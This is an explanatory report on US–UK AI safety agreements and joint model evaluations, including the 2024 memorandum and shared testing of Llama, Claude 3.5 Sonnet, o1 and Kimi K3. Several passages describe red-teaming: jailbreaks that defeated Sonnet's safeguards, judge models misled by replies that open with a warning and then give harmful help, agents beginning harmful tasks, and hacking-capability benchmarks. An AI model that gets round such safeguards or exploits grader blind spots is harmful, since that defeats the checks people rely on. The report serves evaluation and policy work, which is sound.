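# Bilateral AI safety agreements and shared evaluation standards

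## What the agreements promise, and the argument for them

A bilateral AI safety agreement is a written understanding between two governments to test advanced artificial intelligence models together and align their testing methods. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, signed one in Washington on 1 April 2024. SiliconANGLE's *US and UK governments agree deal to collaborate on AI safety testing* (2024) reports that Reuters described it as the world's first bilateral agreement on AI safety. Britain has since made agreements with Australia and others and renewed a partnership with Canada, and a larger group of states works together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). The argument for bilateral agreements is that shared testing methods would help each government accept the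 other's test results, which would reduce the pressure on either to weaken its safety rules.

### Evaluations and the institutes that run them

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are a developer's measures to stop users from getting harmful help from a model. The British institute described its main techniques in an early paper (AI Safety Institute, 2024). Testers can ask a model a fixed set of questions and score the answers automatically. They can have specialists spend time trying to break its safeguards (red-teaming). They can compare how well people carry out a harmful task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search (a human uplift study). They can also give the model tools such as a web browser and see how far it gets on a long task with little supervision (an agent evaluation).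 In one early exercise, the institute's researchers tracked how language models performed on 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023.

A figure like that depends on many choices by the testers, which the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes. For open-ended questions, experts write a rubric of what a right answer must contain, a language model marks the answers against it, and the institute calibrates that marker with scores from human experts. For hacking skills, testers hide a "flag" in a target computer system and count a success when the model finds it. In a step called elicitation, they also try to draw out the model's best performance by rewording prompts, changing settings, training the model further on similar tasks, getting round its safeguards, or building software around it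 that lets it use tools and retry. The institute says it is an open scientific question how much of a model's full ability such work can reach. A light, automated round of testing takes one to two weeks including the report, while a deep one with expert red-teaming can take several weeks.

The British government launched its AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, as part of its science and technology department, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its role is to evaluate advanced models, do basic research on AI safety, and pass information between governments, companies and researchers. It is not a regulator, and by its own account it does not aim to designate any system as "safe" and takes no responsibility for a company's decision to release one.

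The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", and the institute changed its name again. The Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* prints the order's text. NIST's page for the institute, now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists its tasks as voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, help for industry with voluntary standards, and assessments of rival countries' systems.

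CAISI is also to represent US interests abroad and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", a task with no counterpart among the British institute's three functions. It may also be moving closer to the president. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior CAISI officials will move to the White House and answer to two presidential advisers.

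### What a memorandum binds its signatories to

The two governments put their agreement in a memorandum of understanding (MoU), a written statement of what each intends to do. British drafters word such documents so that nobody can mistake them for treaties. In *'Good' or 'bad' practices on the types of provisions*, the treaty lawyer Hill (2024) explains that they call the governments "participants" rather than "parties", use "will" or "intend to" instead of "shall", and provide for settling disputes by consultation rather than binding arbitration. The US State Department similarly says in its *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* that governments can record an understanding without creating obligations under international law, though the document may still carry "significant moral or political weight".

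The choice between a treaty and a memorandum also affects domestic scrutiny. British ministers must normally lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before they ratify it. They don't have to tell Parliament about a memorandum, according to the UK Parliament's *Scrutiny of international agreements*. Britain doesn't usually publish its memoranda either, according to the Inner Temple Library, a law library in London.

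A later US–UK memorandum of understanding (MoU) spells out the standard terms. The two governments signed the *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America* and the United Kingdom, published by the White House, on 18 September 2025 to set up the Technology Prosperity Deal. Under its terms, it creates no legally binding obligations and commits no money. Either government can leave by written notice, which takes effect after 180 days if the two cannot agree on a date. The memorandum's operation also depends on "substantive progress" on a separate economic deal. An MoU is therefore a political commitment, and a government that ignores one loses some standing with the other but breaks no law.

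### The memorandum of 1 April 2024

The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) gives a short summary of the "key elements" of the 2024 agreement. It may omit clauses that are in the memorandum itself. Throughout, the summary phrases commitments as things the parties "intend" to do.

The general aim is an "interoperable programme of work" between the two institutes, with more alignment over time. Each institute should be able to use what the other builds, even if they build different things.

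Most of the later argument rests on one clause under that heading. In it, the institutes say they intend to develop a shared approach to evaluations, including the underlying "methodologies, infrastructures and processes". The summary does not define these three words, but the British institute's own practice suggests what they cover. Its methodology is the choice of questions, elicitation and scoring. Its infrastructure includes Inspect, the open-source software its staff use to write tests. Its processes include writing down the experiments and drafting the report, and having both approved, before the model arrives.

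The institutes also intend to run at least one joint test on a "publicly accessible model". This is a modest plan, since both can access such a model without special permission from its developer.

The next commitment is joint technical research, which is meant to advance scientific knowledge of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) and "facilitate sociotechnical policy alignment on AI safety and security". The second aim extends the cooperation from measurement towards policy, though the governments do not specify which policies they would align or how closely. The institutes promise only to "explore" staff exchanges.

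The clause on information is the most heavily qualified. The institutes intend to share information across the whole range of their work, "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". The mention of contracts matters because companies give the institutes unreleased models and commercial secrets. UK AISI gives each company and each pre-release test a code name and restricts the details to staff who need them. As the summary is worded, if a developer's contract forbids an institute to pass on a result, the contract overrides the memorandum.

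Finally, the two governments intend to build similar partnerships with other countries and to work with other governments on international standards for AI safety testing. They also include "other standards" for the development, deployment and use of frontier models, which goes well beyond testing. Donelan told the House of Commons on 16 April that they would pursue this bilaterally and multilaterally, including at the AI summit in Seoul the following month (UK Parliament, *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research*, 2024).

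The Technology Prosperity Deal of 2025 has a single paragraph on the institutes, which lists best practices in metrology (the science of measurement) and standards for AI models, a better understanding of the most advanced models, and staff exchanges, but not joint testing. In *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025), the White House said the change "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership. The two governments also declared that the deal leaves their existing agreements untouched, so the 2024 memorandum is still the fuller account of what the institutes plan to do together.

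### What the summary leaves out

In the summary, neither government promises to accept the other's test results. The non-binding form cannot explain this, because governments can include recognition in an MoU when they want to. Hill quotes another memorandum in which two countries agree to recognise each other's educational qualifications.

The summary also contains no right of access to any model. Companies hold the models, and no company signed. It sets no score at which the two governments would treat a model as too dangerous to release. It also sets no penalty, so if one institute did not run the joint test, the other could only complain.

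These gaps are easier to see if we separate three kinds of agreement that people often confuse: how to test, whether to accept a result, and what result is good enough. Suppose testers give a model 100 hacking tasks. Two governments agree on how to test when they settle on the same tasks, tools, number of attempts and scoring, so that either institute would find that the model solves about 40. They agree to accept a result when Britain records the American figure of 40 for its own legal or official purposes without rerunning the tasks. They agree on what is good enough when both hold that a model that solves 40 must not be sold without stronger safeguards.

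Each kind of agreement can exist without the others. Britain could accept the American count of 40 and find it tolerable while the United States found it alarming, or the two could share a limit of 40 and each insist on doing its own count. The 2024 summary covers how to test at length but leaves out acceptance of each other's results. Its only reference to what is good enough is the phrase about policy alignment. After its first year of work, the British institute wrote that testers and companies still needed a shared standard for risk and capability thresholds, and that the science was too young for an independent evaluation to certify safety.

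### The case for the agreements in five premises

The governments' own documents contain only parts of the argument. *UK & United States announce partnership on science of AI safety* (2024), the UK government's press release for the signing, refers to a "common approach" to testing and to researchers around the world coming together on "a common scientific foundation". It does not claim that either country would rely on the other's results, or that shared testing would make strict rules easier to keep. The argument that the agreements reduce pressure on safety rules needs both claims, and has five premises in full.

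1. Institutes that test separately get results that cannot be compared. One team may report that a model solves 30 hacking tasks, and another that a rival model solves 50. The gap may lie in the models, or in the prompts, the tools and the number of attempts. UK AISI meets the difficulty even within its own walls, where the time its staff spend on elicitation for one model affects any comparison with the next.

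2. Two institutes can make their methods match. They can use the same software, write common protocols, lend each other staff, and run joint tests to find out where their practice still differs. They would have to be more open with each other than with the public, because UK AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent anyone from manipulating the tests.

3. Matching methods let one government rely on the other's results. If British testers know how their American colleagues reached a figure, and would have reached nearly the same one themselves, they can use it and spend their own weeks on something else.

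4. Reliance makes strict testing cheaper and reduces the gain from lax rules. Say that a developer wants to sell in both countries, that each requires a test, and that a test costs the developer an amount *c* in money and delay. If neither country accepts the other's test, the developer pays 2*c*, and a country that drops its requirement saves the developer *c*. That saving is something it can offer to attract business. If each accepts the other's test, the developer pays *c* once and satisfies both. A country that now drops its requirement saves the developer nothing, because the developer still needs the test for the other market. The temptation to undercut is the engine of what economists call a race to the bottom, in which states weaken their rules one after another and all end with weaker rules than each would have preferred.

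5. What two governments agree spreads to others. A country with a small institute, or none, can take over methods that two larger ones have already tried out, and bodies that write international standards can begin from a working text. The clause on partnerships with other countries rests on this expectation.

The benefits claimed for the agreements depend on different premises. If separate tests are hard to compare and the institutes can fix this, that alone is a reason to welcome joint testing as good science. The hope of less pressure on safety rules also depends on countries relying on each other's results, and on this saving enough to change what governments and companies do. The expectation that agreements will spread matters only for how far the benefits extend beyond the first two countries.

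The list also assumes that both governments can obtain the models. The joint test in the 2024 memorandum uses a model that anyone can access, but tests before release require access from the developers. British access began before the Bletchley summit, when Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic voluntarily promised to let Britain's institute test their latest models before release, as the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* recounts. The AI Security Institute's website now advertises "priority access to top models" to potential recruits. CAISI also works through agreements with the companies, and NIST (2026) reports that developers often supply it with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed.

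Which version of the model an institute receives matters as much as when it receives it. UK AISI wants a copy that the developer has trained to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests, and it wants to be able to switch off other safeguards and train the model further. If one institute gets all of this and the other gets only the public version, they can follow the same protocol and still report different results.

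## When two institutes' test results can be compared

The first premise in the case for bilateral agreements is that institutes working separately don't get comparable results. Results are comparable if the differences between them come from the models and not from the testers' choices. The best evidence on this comes from three joint exercises in 2024 and 2025, in which members of the Network tested the same models.

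### How a score comes about

GSM8K is a public benchmark, a fixed set of school maths questions. Before putting one of these questions to a model, the tester picks an edition of the benchmark and a copy of the model. Some copies are quantised, meaning the model's internal numbers are rounded to save memory, and companies that host the same open model may let it handle different lengths of text.

The tester then writes a prompt. It may contain only the question (zero-shot) or include worked examples before it (an eight-shot prompt has eight). It may also tell the model to reason step by step before answering (chain-of-thought prompting). The temperature setting controls how randomly the model picks each token, which is a word or piece of a word. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token, and at higher values it picks unlikely ones more often. A token limit caps the length of the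 reply. If a model needs 600 tokens of reasoning and the limit is 500, it scores zero because it never reaches its answer, even if its arithmetic is correct.

The tester next marks the model's replies. In a maths test, a short program called a parser usually extracts a number from the reply and compares it with the answer key. If the parser takes the last number in the text, and the model correctly writes that 18 eggs are left of the original 24, the parser records 24 and marks the answer wrong. Human markers or a language model mark open-ended replies. At every stage, the tester also decides how much elicitation to do.

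### The 2024 pilot

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes measured how much such choices can change a score by running Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on public benchmarks. The benchmarks were easy by the standards of the time because the institutes wanted to compare procedures, not learn anything new about Llama. Their technical staff met weekly and recorded their settings. They used UK AISI's Inspect and Moonshot, an open-source toolkit that the Singaporean institute uses. Both can send questions to a model, handle errors and log the replies. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, published by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes under its original name, reports the results.

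| Institute | GSM8K accuracy (%) | SQuAD2.0 F1 score (%) | Prompt for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (at first 89.9) | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, detailed instructions, chain of thought |

On GSM8K, all three institutes used eight worked examples and chain of thought, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. Singapore's first score was still more than six points below the American one. The teams exchanged code and logs, read the model's replies together, and traced the gap to differences in parsing and token limits. Fixing these raised Singapore's score from 89.9% to 96.2% and cut its wrong answers by about three-fifths, so most of the failures in its first result came from the test setup rather than from Llama.

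That left a gap of 1.6 points between Britain and the United States. Whether the gap is more than noise depends on what the ± figures mean, and the institutes did not define them. If each is one standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) and the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.6² + 0.5²), or about 0.78 points. The gap is then 2.05 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about 4% of the time. If each ± instead marks a 95% confidence interval, the standard error of the difference is about 0.40 points. The gap is then about four standard errors, and chance alone would very rarely produce one that large.

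The size of the figures makes the first reading more likely. GSM8K's standard test set has 1,319 questions, and with that many, the usual formula for the standard error of a percentage gives 0.61 percentage points for the British score and 0.51 for the American one. On that reading, the gap between the scores is only just statistically significant at the conventional 5% level.

Both teams put the same questions to the same model, so their results are not independent, and the proper comparison uses only the questions that Llama got right for one team and wrong for the other. Llama got roughly 69 questions wrong in the British test and 48 in the American one, a gap of about 21. If it missed none of the same questions in both tests, 117 results would differ, and the gap would be about 1.9 standard errors (21 divided by √117). If it missed the same 30 hard questions in both, only 57 would differ,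 and the gap would be 2.8 standard errors. Some overlap is likely, so the gap is probably not due to chance. If so, the cause must lie in the testing, since the model was the same. The British team's worked examples are an obvious possible cause, because Singapore used the American ones and finished within 0.2 points of the American score, but this is a guess.

NIST has since published a report, AI 800-3, on how to calculate such margins of error, using data from 22 language models on three benchmarks. A better margin would settle disputes like the one over 1.6 points but would not help with the larger gap on the other benchmark.

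SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the passage does not answer, to see whether the model makes up an answer. Its F1 score combines precision (the share of the model's answer that matches the reference answer) and recall (the share of the reference answer that the model gives). With precision *p* and recall *r*, F1 = 2*pr*/(*p* + *r*). If the reference answer has two words and the model gives those two plus two more, precision is 0.5, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.67. Telling the model to answer in as few words as possible can therefore raise its score without improving its reading.

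The American team spent extra time on its prompt and scored 9.4 points above the British team. This time the gap came from different amounts of elicitation rather than a mistake, so the teams reported a range of scores across prompting strategies.

Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model with an F1 score above 80. Llama would need them according to the American test, but not according to the British and Singaporean ones. Adding more questions would not resolve the conflict, because the American score is above 80 by nine times its ± figure. Which test is right depends on the purpose of the law. If the law concerns what a skilled user could get out of the model, the American result is the relevant one, and the British result shows only that a basic prompt does not reach the threshold. If it concerns ordinary use, the basic prompt may be the better guide. The threshold is therefore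 unclear unless the law also states how much effort testers must put into getting the model to perform well.

The same problem can reverse a ranking. Suppose Britain tested another model with its basic prompt and the model scored 78. It would look weaker than Llama if compared with Llama's American score of 82.7, but it would be stronger under equal conditions, because Llama scored only 73.3 on the British test.

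The pilot therefore supports the first premise, with a qualification. The institutes could not accept each other's scores without checking them, but once they shared code and logs, they could explain most of the differences within weeks.

### Graders in ten languages

The Network's next exercise, which it presented in Paris in February 2025, mainly raised a question about how to mark models' replies. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) gives a short account of the exercise, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full one. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine other languages, including Japanese, Telugu and Kiswahili. Singapore then ran the prompts on two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2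 (27B), to test whether their safeguards held against requests involving crime, privacy violations, intellectual property theft and attempts to get round the model's instructions. A third model judged whether each reply was acceptable, and people fluent in the language checked its judgements.

The judge disagreed with the human markers in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The rate was above 5% in six of the ten languages. The most common disagreement occurred when the model opened with a warning but then gave harmful help, and the judge based its verdict on the warning.

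Errors of this kind can greatly change a headline result. In one Japanese set of 400 replies, human markers found 81 unacceptable, and the judge passed 40 of those. A tester who relied on the judge would have reported a failure rate of about 10% instead of 20%. For the other model, the judge passed 19 of the 30 replies that people had failed. In both sets, the judge never failed a reply that people had accepted, so it might still serve as a first filter. But two institutes with different judges could easily report different failure rates for the same replies.

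Human markers disagree too. Vij and colleagues describe a case in which a model gave similar accounts in English and French of how to disable copyright protection. The English marker thought the account was too vague to be useful, while the French marker thought it was detailed enough to act on. The Canadian team, which handled Cantonese, found that some prompts meant to test for misuse did not do so under Canadian law. The Japanese team noted that its markers could see the judge's verdict and the model's name while they worked. This may have made them more likely to agree with the judge, in which case the true rate of disagreement is higher.

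In a parallel set of hacking tests, Britain ran Mistral Large on two benchmarks. The members agreed on the prompts beforehand and all read the logs in Inspect, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes says made the review faster than in the pilot. This is a gain in efficiency but weaker evidence about comparability, because institutes have little chance to disagree when one of them runs nearly all the tests. Only Japan and Australia repeated parts of the language tests on their own systems, in Japanese and Mandarin.

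### Agents

By July 2025 the Network had moved on to testing agents, which are models that use tools. UK AISI published a summary that month, *International joint testing exercise*, and Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give the full report in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*. Both identify the models by letter instead of by name.

Singapore led a set of tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In one kind of task, the agent had to post tweets from a file, and one of the tweets contained a password. The agent passed if it left the password out or asked the user what to do. Averaged across languages, Model A passed about 46% of tasks and Model B about 23%. Each test was run once with simulated tools, and a difference of two percentage points in one language is about three tasks.

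Two judge models disagreed with the human markers in about 23% and 28% of cases on average, and one reached 41% in its worst language. These rates are higher than in the language exercise, although the tasks and models differed. If every disagreement of the better judge were a pass that should have been a fail, it would inflate a pass rate by about 23 points, as much as the gap between Models A and B. Testers could not correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount, because the judges were more lenient than people in most languages but stricter in Mandarin.

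Some of the disagreement came from the definition of a pass. Agents sometimes began a harmful task and then stopped to ask the user a question. People marked this as a fail because the agent had started the task, while some judges marked it as a pass because the agent hadn't finished. Clearer rules could fix this, but they could not fix the cases where a judge mistook a request to move money out of stolen accounts for a harmless one.

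Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models, E and F, on hacking tasks and varied the settings one at a time. They used Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level tasks, and Intercode, a set of 79 easier ones. Many of the changes made little difference. Neither changing the prompt nor removing a single tool had a significant effect on the success rate. Without the tool for running Python, for instance, the agents ran it from the command line. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no additional successes.

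Seah and colleagues report that Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39% as temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, while Model F's barely changed. (UK AISI's summary swaps the two models, but the detailed data in the full report indicate that the drop was in Model E's score.) Model F's score probably held steady because it ran with two further settings that rule out improbable tokens. The same temperature therefore allowed less randomness in Model F than in Model E, so an agreement to test everything at 0.7 would not have made the conditions equal.

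Two institutes with identical logs could also publish different scores if they count repeated attempts differently. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some of its ten attempts but not others. If it solves a task three times out of ten, an institute that reports the average gives it 0.3 for that task, while one that counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds (a measure written pass@10) gives it full marks.

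Other failures came from problems with the tests, not the models. A keyword search found signs of a broken test environment, such as missing files or services that did not respond, in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. One task's instructions named the file to read as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", and the error caused four failures in ten attempts.

The pilot found that small differences in method can have a large effect, but in these results many did not. Both models solved only about a tenth of Cybench, so the effect of changing a setting would have been hard to see. Testers cannot tell in advance which settings will matter for a new model, which makes it difficult to set a common protocol. UK AISI advises trying a range of settings on a few tasks before the full test.

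### What the written guidance settles

In July 2026 the Network, under its current name (NAAIMES for short), turned these lessons into its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The document is for outside testers who use existing benchmarks, and covers tests marked by software or a judge model. It builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft by CAISI on the same kind of test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced that draft in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. It describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary, and the Network's July document still links to that first draft.

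The Network gives its firmest advice on marking. Testers who compare models should always use the same criteria and graders, and they should check a judge model against human marks on a sample of replies. They should keep full logs, including the model version, the hosting company and all the settings. They should also tune their prompts on different questions from those they use for the final score. As a starting point, the Network suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, plus a handful for early experiments. Without this split, a tester can fit the prompt to the final test questions and report a score that the model would not reach on new ones.

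The guidance is much looser about how the model produces its replies. Testers should hold prompts and settings constant to compare how models respond to a given prompt, but may adapt them to each model to measure its best performance. The guidance sets no standard temperature, token limit or number of attempts, and no maximum rate of disagreement between judge and human. Its usual advice is to record the choice and justify it.

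If testers had followed this guidance in the 2024 pilot, they would probably have caught Singapore's first GSM8K error, because it calls for reading failed replies and comparing early results with published scores. The guidance would not have closed the gap on SQuAD2.0. The British could have justified a basic prompt and the Americans an elaborate one, so both could have followed the guidance and still scored 9.4 points apart. A regulator with a limit of 80 would know why the scores differed but would still have to choose between them.

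According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), NIST's draft treats the number of attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, and lists the release of full transcripts only as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that the same agent often succeeds at a task on one run and fails it on the next. They want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and used five per task in their own tests.

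The Network's document also leaves out several topics, including agent evaluations, attacks on safeguards, human uplift studies and the interpretation of results. Governments rely on many of these to judge models' dangerous abilities. The Network will address agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

In August 2026 NIST opened a draft testing framework, AI 200-2, for comment until 6 October. It is also launching a programme that tests models on data they have not seen before, beginning with models that handle both images and text, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports. A single tester with hidden questions can compare models without matching anyone else's methods, but this does not make an American score comparable with a British one.

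Secrecy limits what public guidance can achieve, because outsiders cannot fully check whether two results on the most dangerous abilities are comparable. The Canadian institute argues in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), that testers should disclose enough for others to understand and trust a result. UK AISI notes that the paper makes an exception for sensitive material, such as test questions on hacking or on chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, which could help attackers or leak into a model's training data.

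## What the United States and Britain have tested together

The second premise is that two institutes can make their methods match, and the United States and Britain have had the most time to do so. UK AISI lists three model evaluations published with its American counterpart: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024, OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July 2026.

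The institutes call all three "joint", but the word covers two arrangements. In parallel tests, each institute runs its own tasks on the same model and they publish their results side by side. In a shared test, the kind the premise is about, they use one method and report one result. Parallel tests need little more than goodwill and access to the model, while a shared test requires the institutes to agree on the tasks, tools and scoring.

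### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The institutes had a limited period to test an upgraded Sonnet before Anthropic released it on 22 October 2024. They gave Anthropic their findings before the release and published them four weeks after it. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes "separate but complementary tests" of the model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and of its safeguards. The institutes compared the model with existing "reference models", including the previous Sonnet.

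To test hacking ability, the American team used the 40 public tasks in Cybench. The new Sonnet solved 32.5% of them in at least one of ten attempts, and the best reference model solved 35%. The British team used 47 tasks, 15 from a public competition and 32 developed privately, and had experts grade them by the skill a person would need. At the "cybersecurity apprentice" level (one to three years of professional experience), the new Sonnet solved 36% and the best reference model solved 29%.

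The new model solved one fewer of the American tasks than an existing model (13 against 14) and one more of the British tasks (5 against 4, out of 14 at that level). The American order reverses if we compare average success rates per attempt, which were 26.5% for the new Sonnet and 25.8% for the best reference model. In their technical report, US AISI and UK AISI put the American differences below measurement error. The two results therefore neither contradict nor confirm each other.

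The institutes tested the model separately and on different tasks, but their procedures already largely matched. Both gave the model a task and a set of tools, ran the command it proposed, showed it the output, and repeated this until it succeeded or ran out of steps. Both counted a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. The American team had also adapted Cybench to run on Inspect, the British software.

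The American and British teams each found that they could usually defeat the version of the safeguards they tested. The Americans tried publicly available jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), and the British tried both public and private ones. The two results together are stronger evidence than either alone, because a mistake in one team's setup would probably not have affected the other's.

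A shared test of safeguards would be harder to design than one of hacking skill. Hacking tests can be scored by whether the model finds a hidden flag, but scoring a refusal requires rules about which requests are harmful. The institutes noted that ideas of what counts as a harmful request differ between developers and between countries, including the United States and Britain.

In biology, the American team published its results on multiple-choice questions about laboratory research, but the British institute withheld its findings and gave no reason. Readers therefore cannot compare the two sets of results or tell whether the British tests were harder, covered more dangerous topics, or led to a different conclusion.

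### OpenAI's o1

The institutes repeated the arrangement with o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December 2024. This time the results from the two sets of hacking tasks differed more (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The last column below converts the percentages into numbers of tasks.

| Model tested | Hacking tasks | New model | Best reference model | Difference in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | US: 40 public tasks | 32.5% | 35% | 1 fewer |
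| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | UK: apprentice level | 36% | 29% | 1 more |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | UK: technical non-expert level | 90% | 82% | about 2 more |
| o1 | US: 40 public tasks | 45% | 35% | 4 more |
| o1 | UK: apprentice level | 46% or 36% | 46% | none, or about 1 fewer |
| o1 | UK: technical non-expert level | 79% | 90% | about 3 fewer |

o1's score on the British apprentice-level tasks appears as 46% in the summary of findings and 36% in the detailed results, with no explanation. With either score, o1 did not beat the new Sonnet at that level, and it did worse on the easier tasks. On the American tasks, o1 solved every task any reference model solved, plus three that none did.

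The American result is weaker evidence than it appears that OpenAI had made a clear advance in hacking ability. The new Sonnet solved 14 of the American tasks, and o1 solved the same 14 and four others, so the models differed on only four tasks. If the two models were equally good, either would be equally likely to be the one that solved each of those four, and the chance that the same model would solve all four is 1 in 8. The British team likewise judged most of the differences it found to be within the margin of error.

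Scores also changed when the institutes repeated their tests. The American team ran the older models on Cybench again for the o1 report. In November the previous Sonnet had solved 14 tasks and the new one 13, but in December the previous one solved 13 and the new one 14. The new Sonnet's score on the British apprentice-level tasks also rose, from 36% of 14 tasks to 46% of 13, which is about one more task solved. One institute's ranking of two models can reverse within a month, so a small disagreement between two institutes is weak evidence about whether their methods match.

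The version of o1 that both teams received also had trouble using tools and formatting its output. The teams adjusted their prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors, but warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher. These faults matter in software development, where o1 scored 48% against 49% for the best reference model on the American tasks, and 50% against 67% on the British tasks.

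Britain again withheld its biology findings. Both technical reports state that the results do not indicate whether a model is safe or appropriate to release. The institutes therefore shared some measurements but made no common judgement about how to act on them.

### A division of labour

UK AISI lists no further joint evaluation of a named model for 19 months after the o1 report. The two institutes still worked with the same companies in that time, but largely on different problems. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two projects. CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. From May 2025, UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and wrote more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

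CAISI (2025) described its work with OpenAI and Anthropic as "completed in partnership with the UK AI Security Institute". OpenAI's account describes no test that both institutes ran. The only link it draws between the projects is that OpenAI used lessons from the testing of its biological safeguards, including UK AISI's testing, to protect its agents. Dividing the work this way makes good use of scarce experts, but neither institute has a figure to compare with the other's, so we cannot tell from this work whether their methods agree.

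In 2026, UK AISI continued to publish separately, releasing its evaluations of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 without an American co-author. In October, after reports that the White House had asked developers to withhold new models from British testers, the minister Kanishka Narayan said that the institute was testing the latest generation of models and working with the US government. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* does not specify whether any of this involves a shared test. The same month, UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) named the institute's American counterpart among the bodies it had worked with over three years of testing and research.

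### Kimi K3

The clearest example of a shared test so far is UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The institutes published it jointly, with one set of results, a week after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026.

One of their two main tests was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known software flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%. GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model in this field (meaning anyone can download and run it), scored 24%. Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious stage on any of the flaws, while the leading models reached it on an average of 20.

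The second test used a simulated company network with a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten attempts, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the leading American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the path once, while the two most reliable models had completed it six and seven times in ten. One success in ten is a rough measure, consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45% (exact 95% confidence interval). The average step reached is a better basis for comparison because it uses information from all ten attempts.

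For Kimi K3, the institutes shared tasks, a scoring scale and a published conclusion, none of which they had shared for Sonnet or o1. The assessment seems to combine British and American methods. The simulated network resembles the ones UK AISI uses in its own work, and the charts, which are credited to CAISI, place each model on a scale where 400 more points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. A model 400 points above one that solves half the tasks would solve about 91% of them (odds of 10 to 1).

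UK AISI and CAISI do not state who ran which test, or whether both teams ran any of them. If one team ran the tests and the other reviewed the logs, the single result shows that they could agree on a method, but not that they would have obtained the same number independently. The parallel tests of 2024 were weak in a different way, because the two teams worked independently but used different tasks. The best check would be for both institutes to run the same tasks separately on a frontier model and compare their scores, as they did with Llama and much easier questions in the 2024 pilot.

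The institutes call the assessment preliminary, and it has considerable technical limits. The institutes ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Kimi K3's overall hacking score comes from ExploitBench alone, while the other models' scores draw on more tasks in more areas, so its score would be misleading if Kimi K3 were unusually good or bad at the skill ExploitBench tests. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so completing it shows that a model can attack small, weakly defended systems, but not that it can attack well-guarded ones.

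A Chinese model was also a convenient subject. Neither government had to protect a domestic developer's secrets when reporting on Kimi K3, and the main finding, that it trailed the leading American models, was unlikely to embarrass either of them. In their 2024 reports, the institutes did publish an unwelcome finding about an American company, that Sonnet's safeguards failed, but they presented their results separately. They have yet to publish a joint verdict on an American frontier model.

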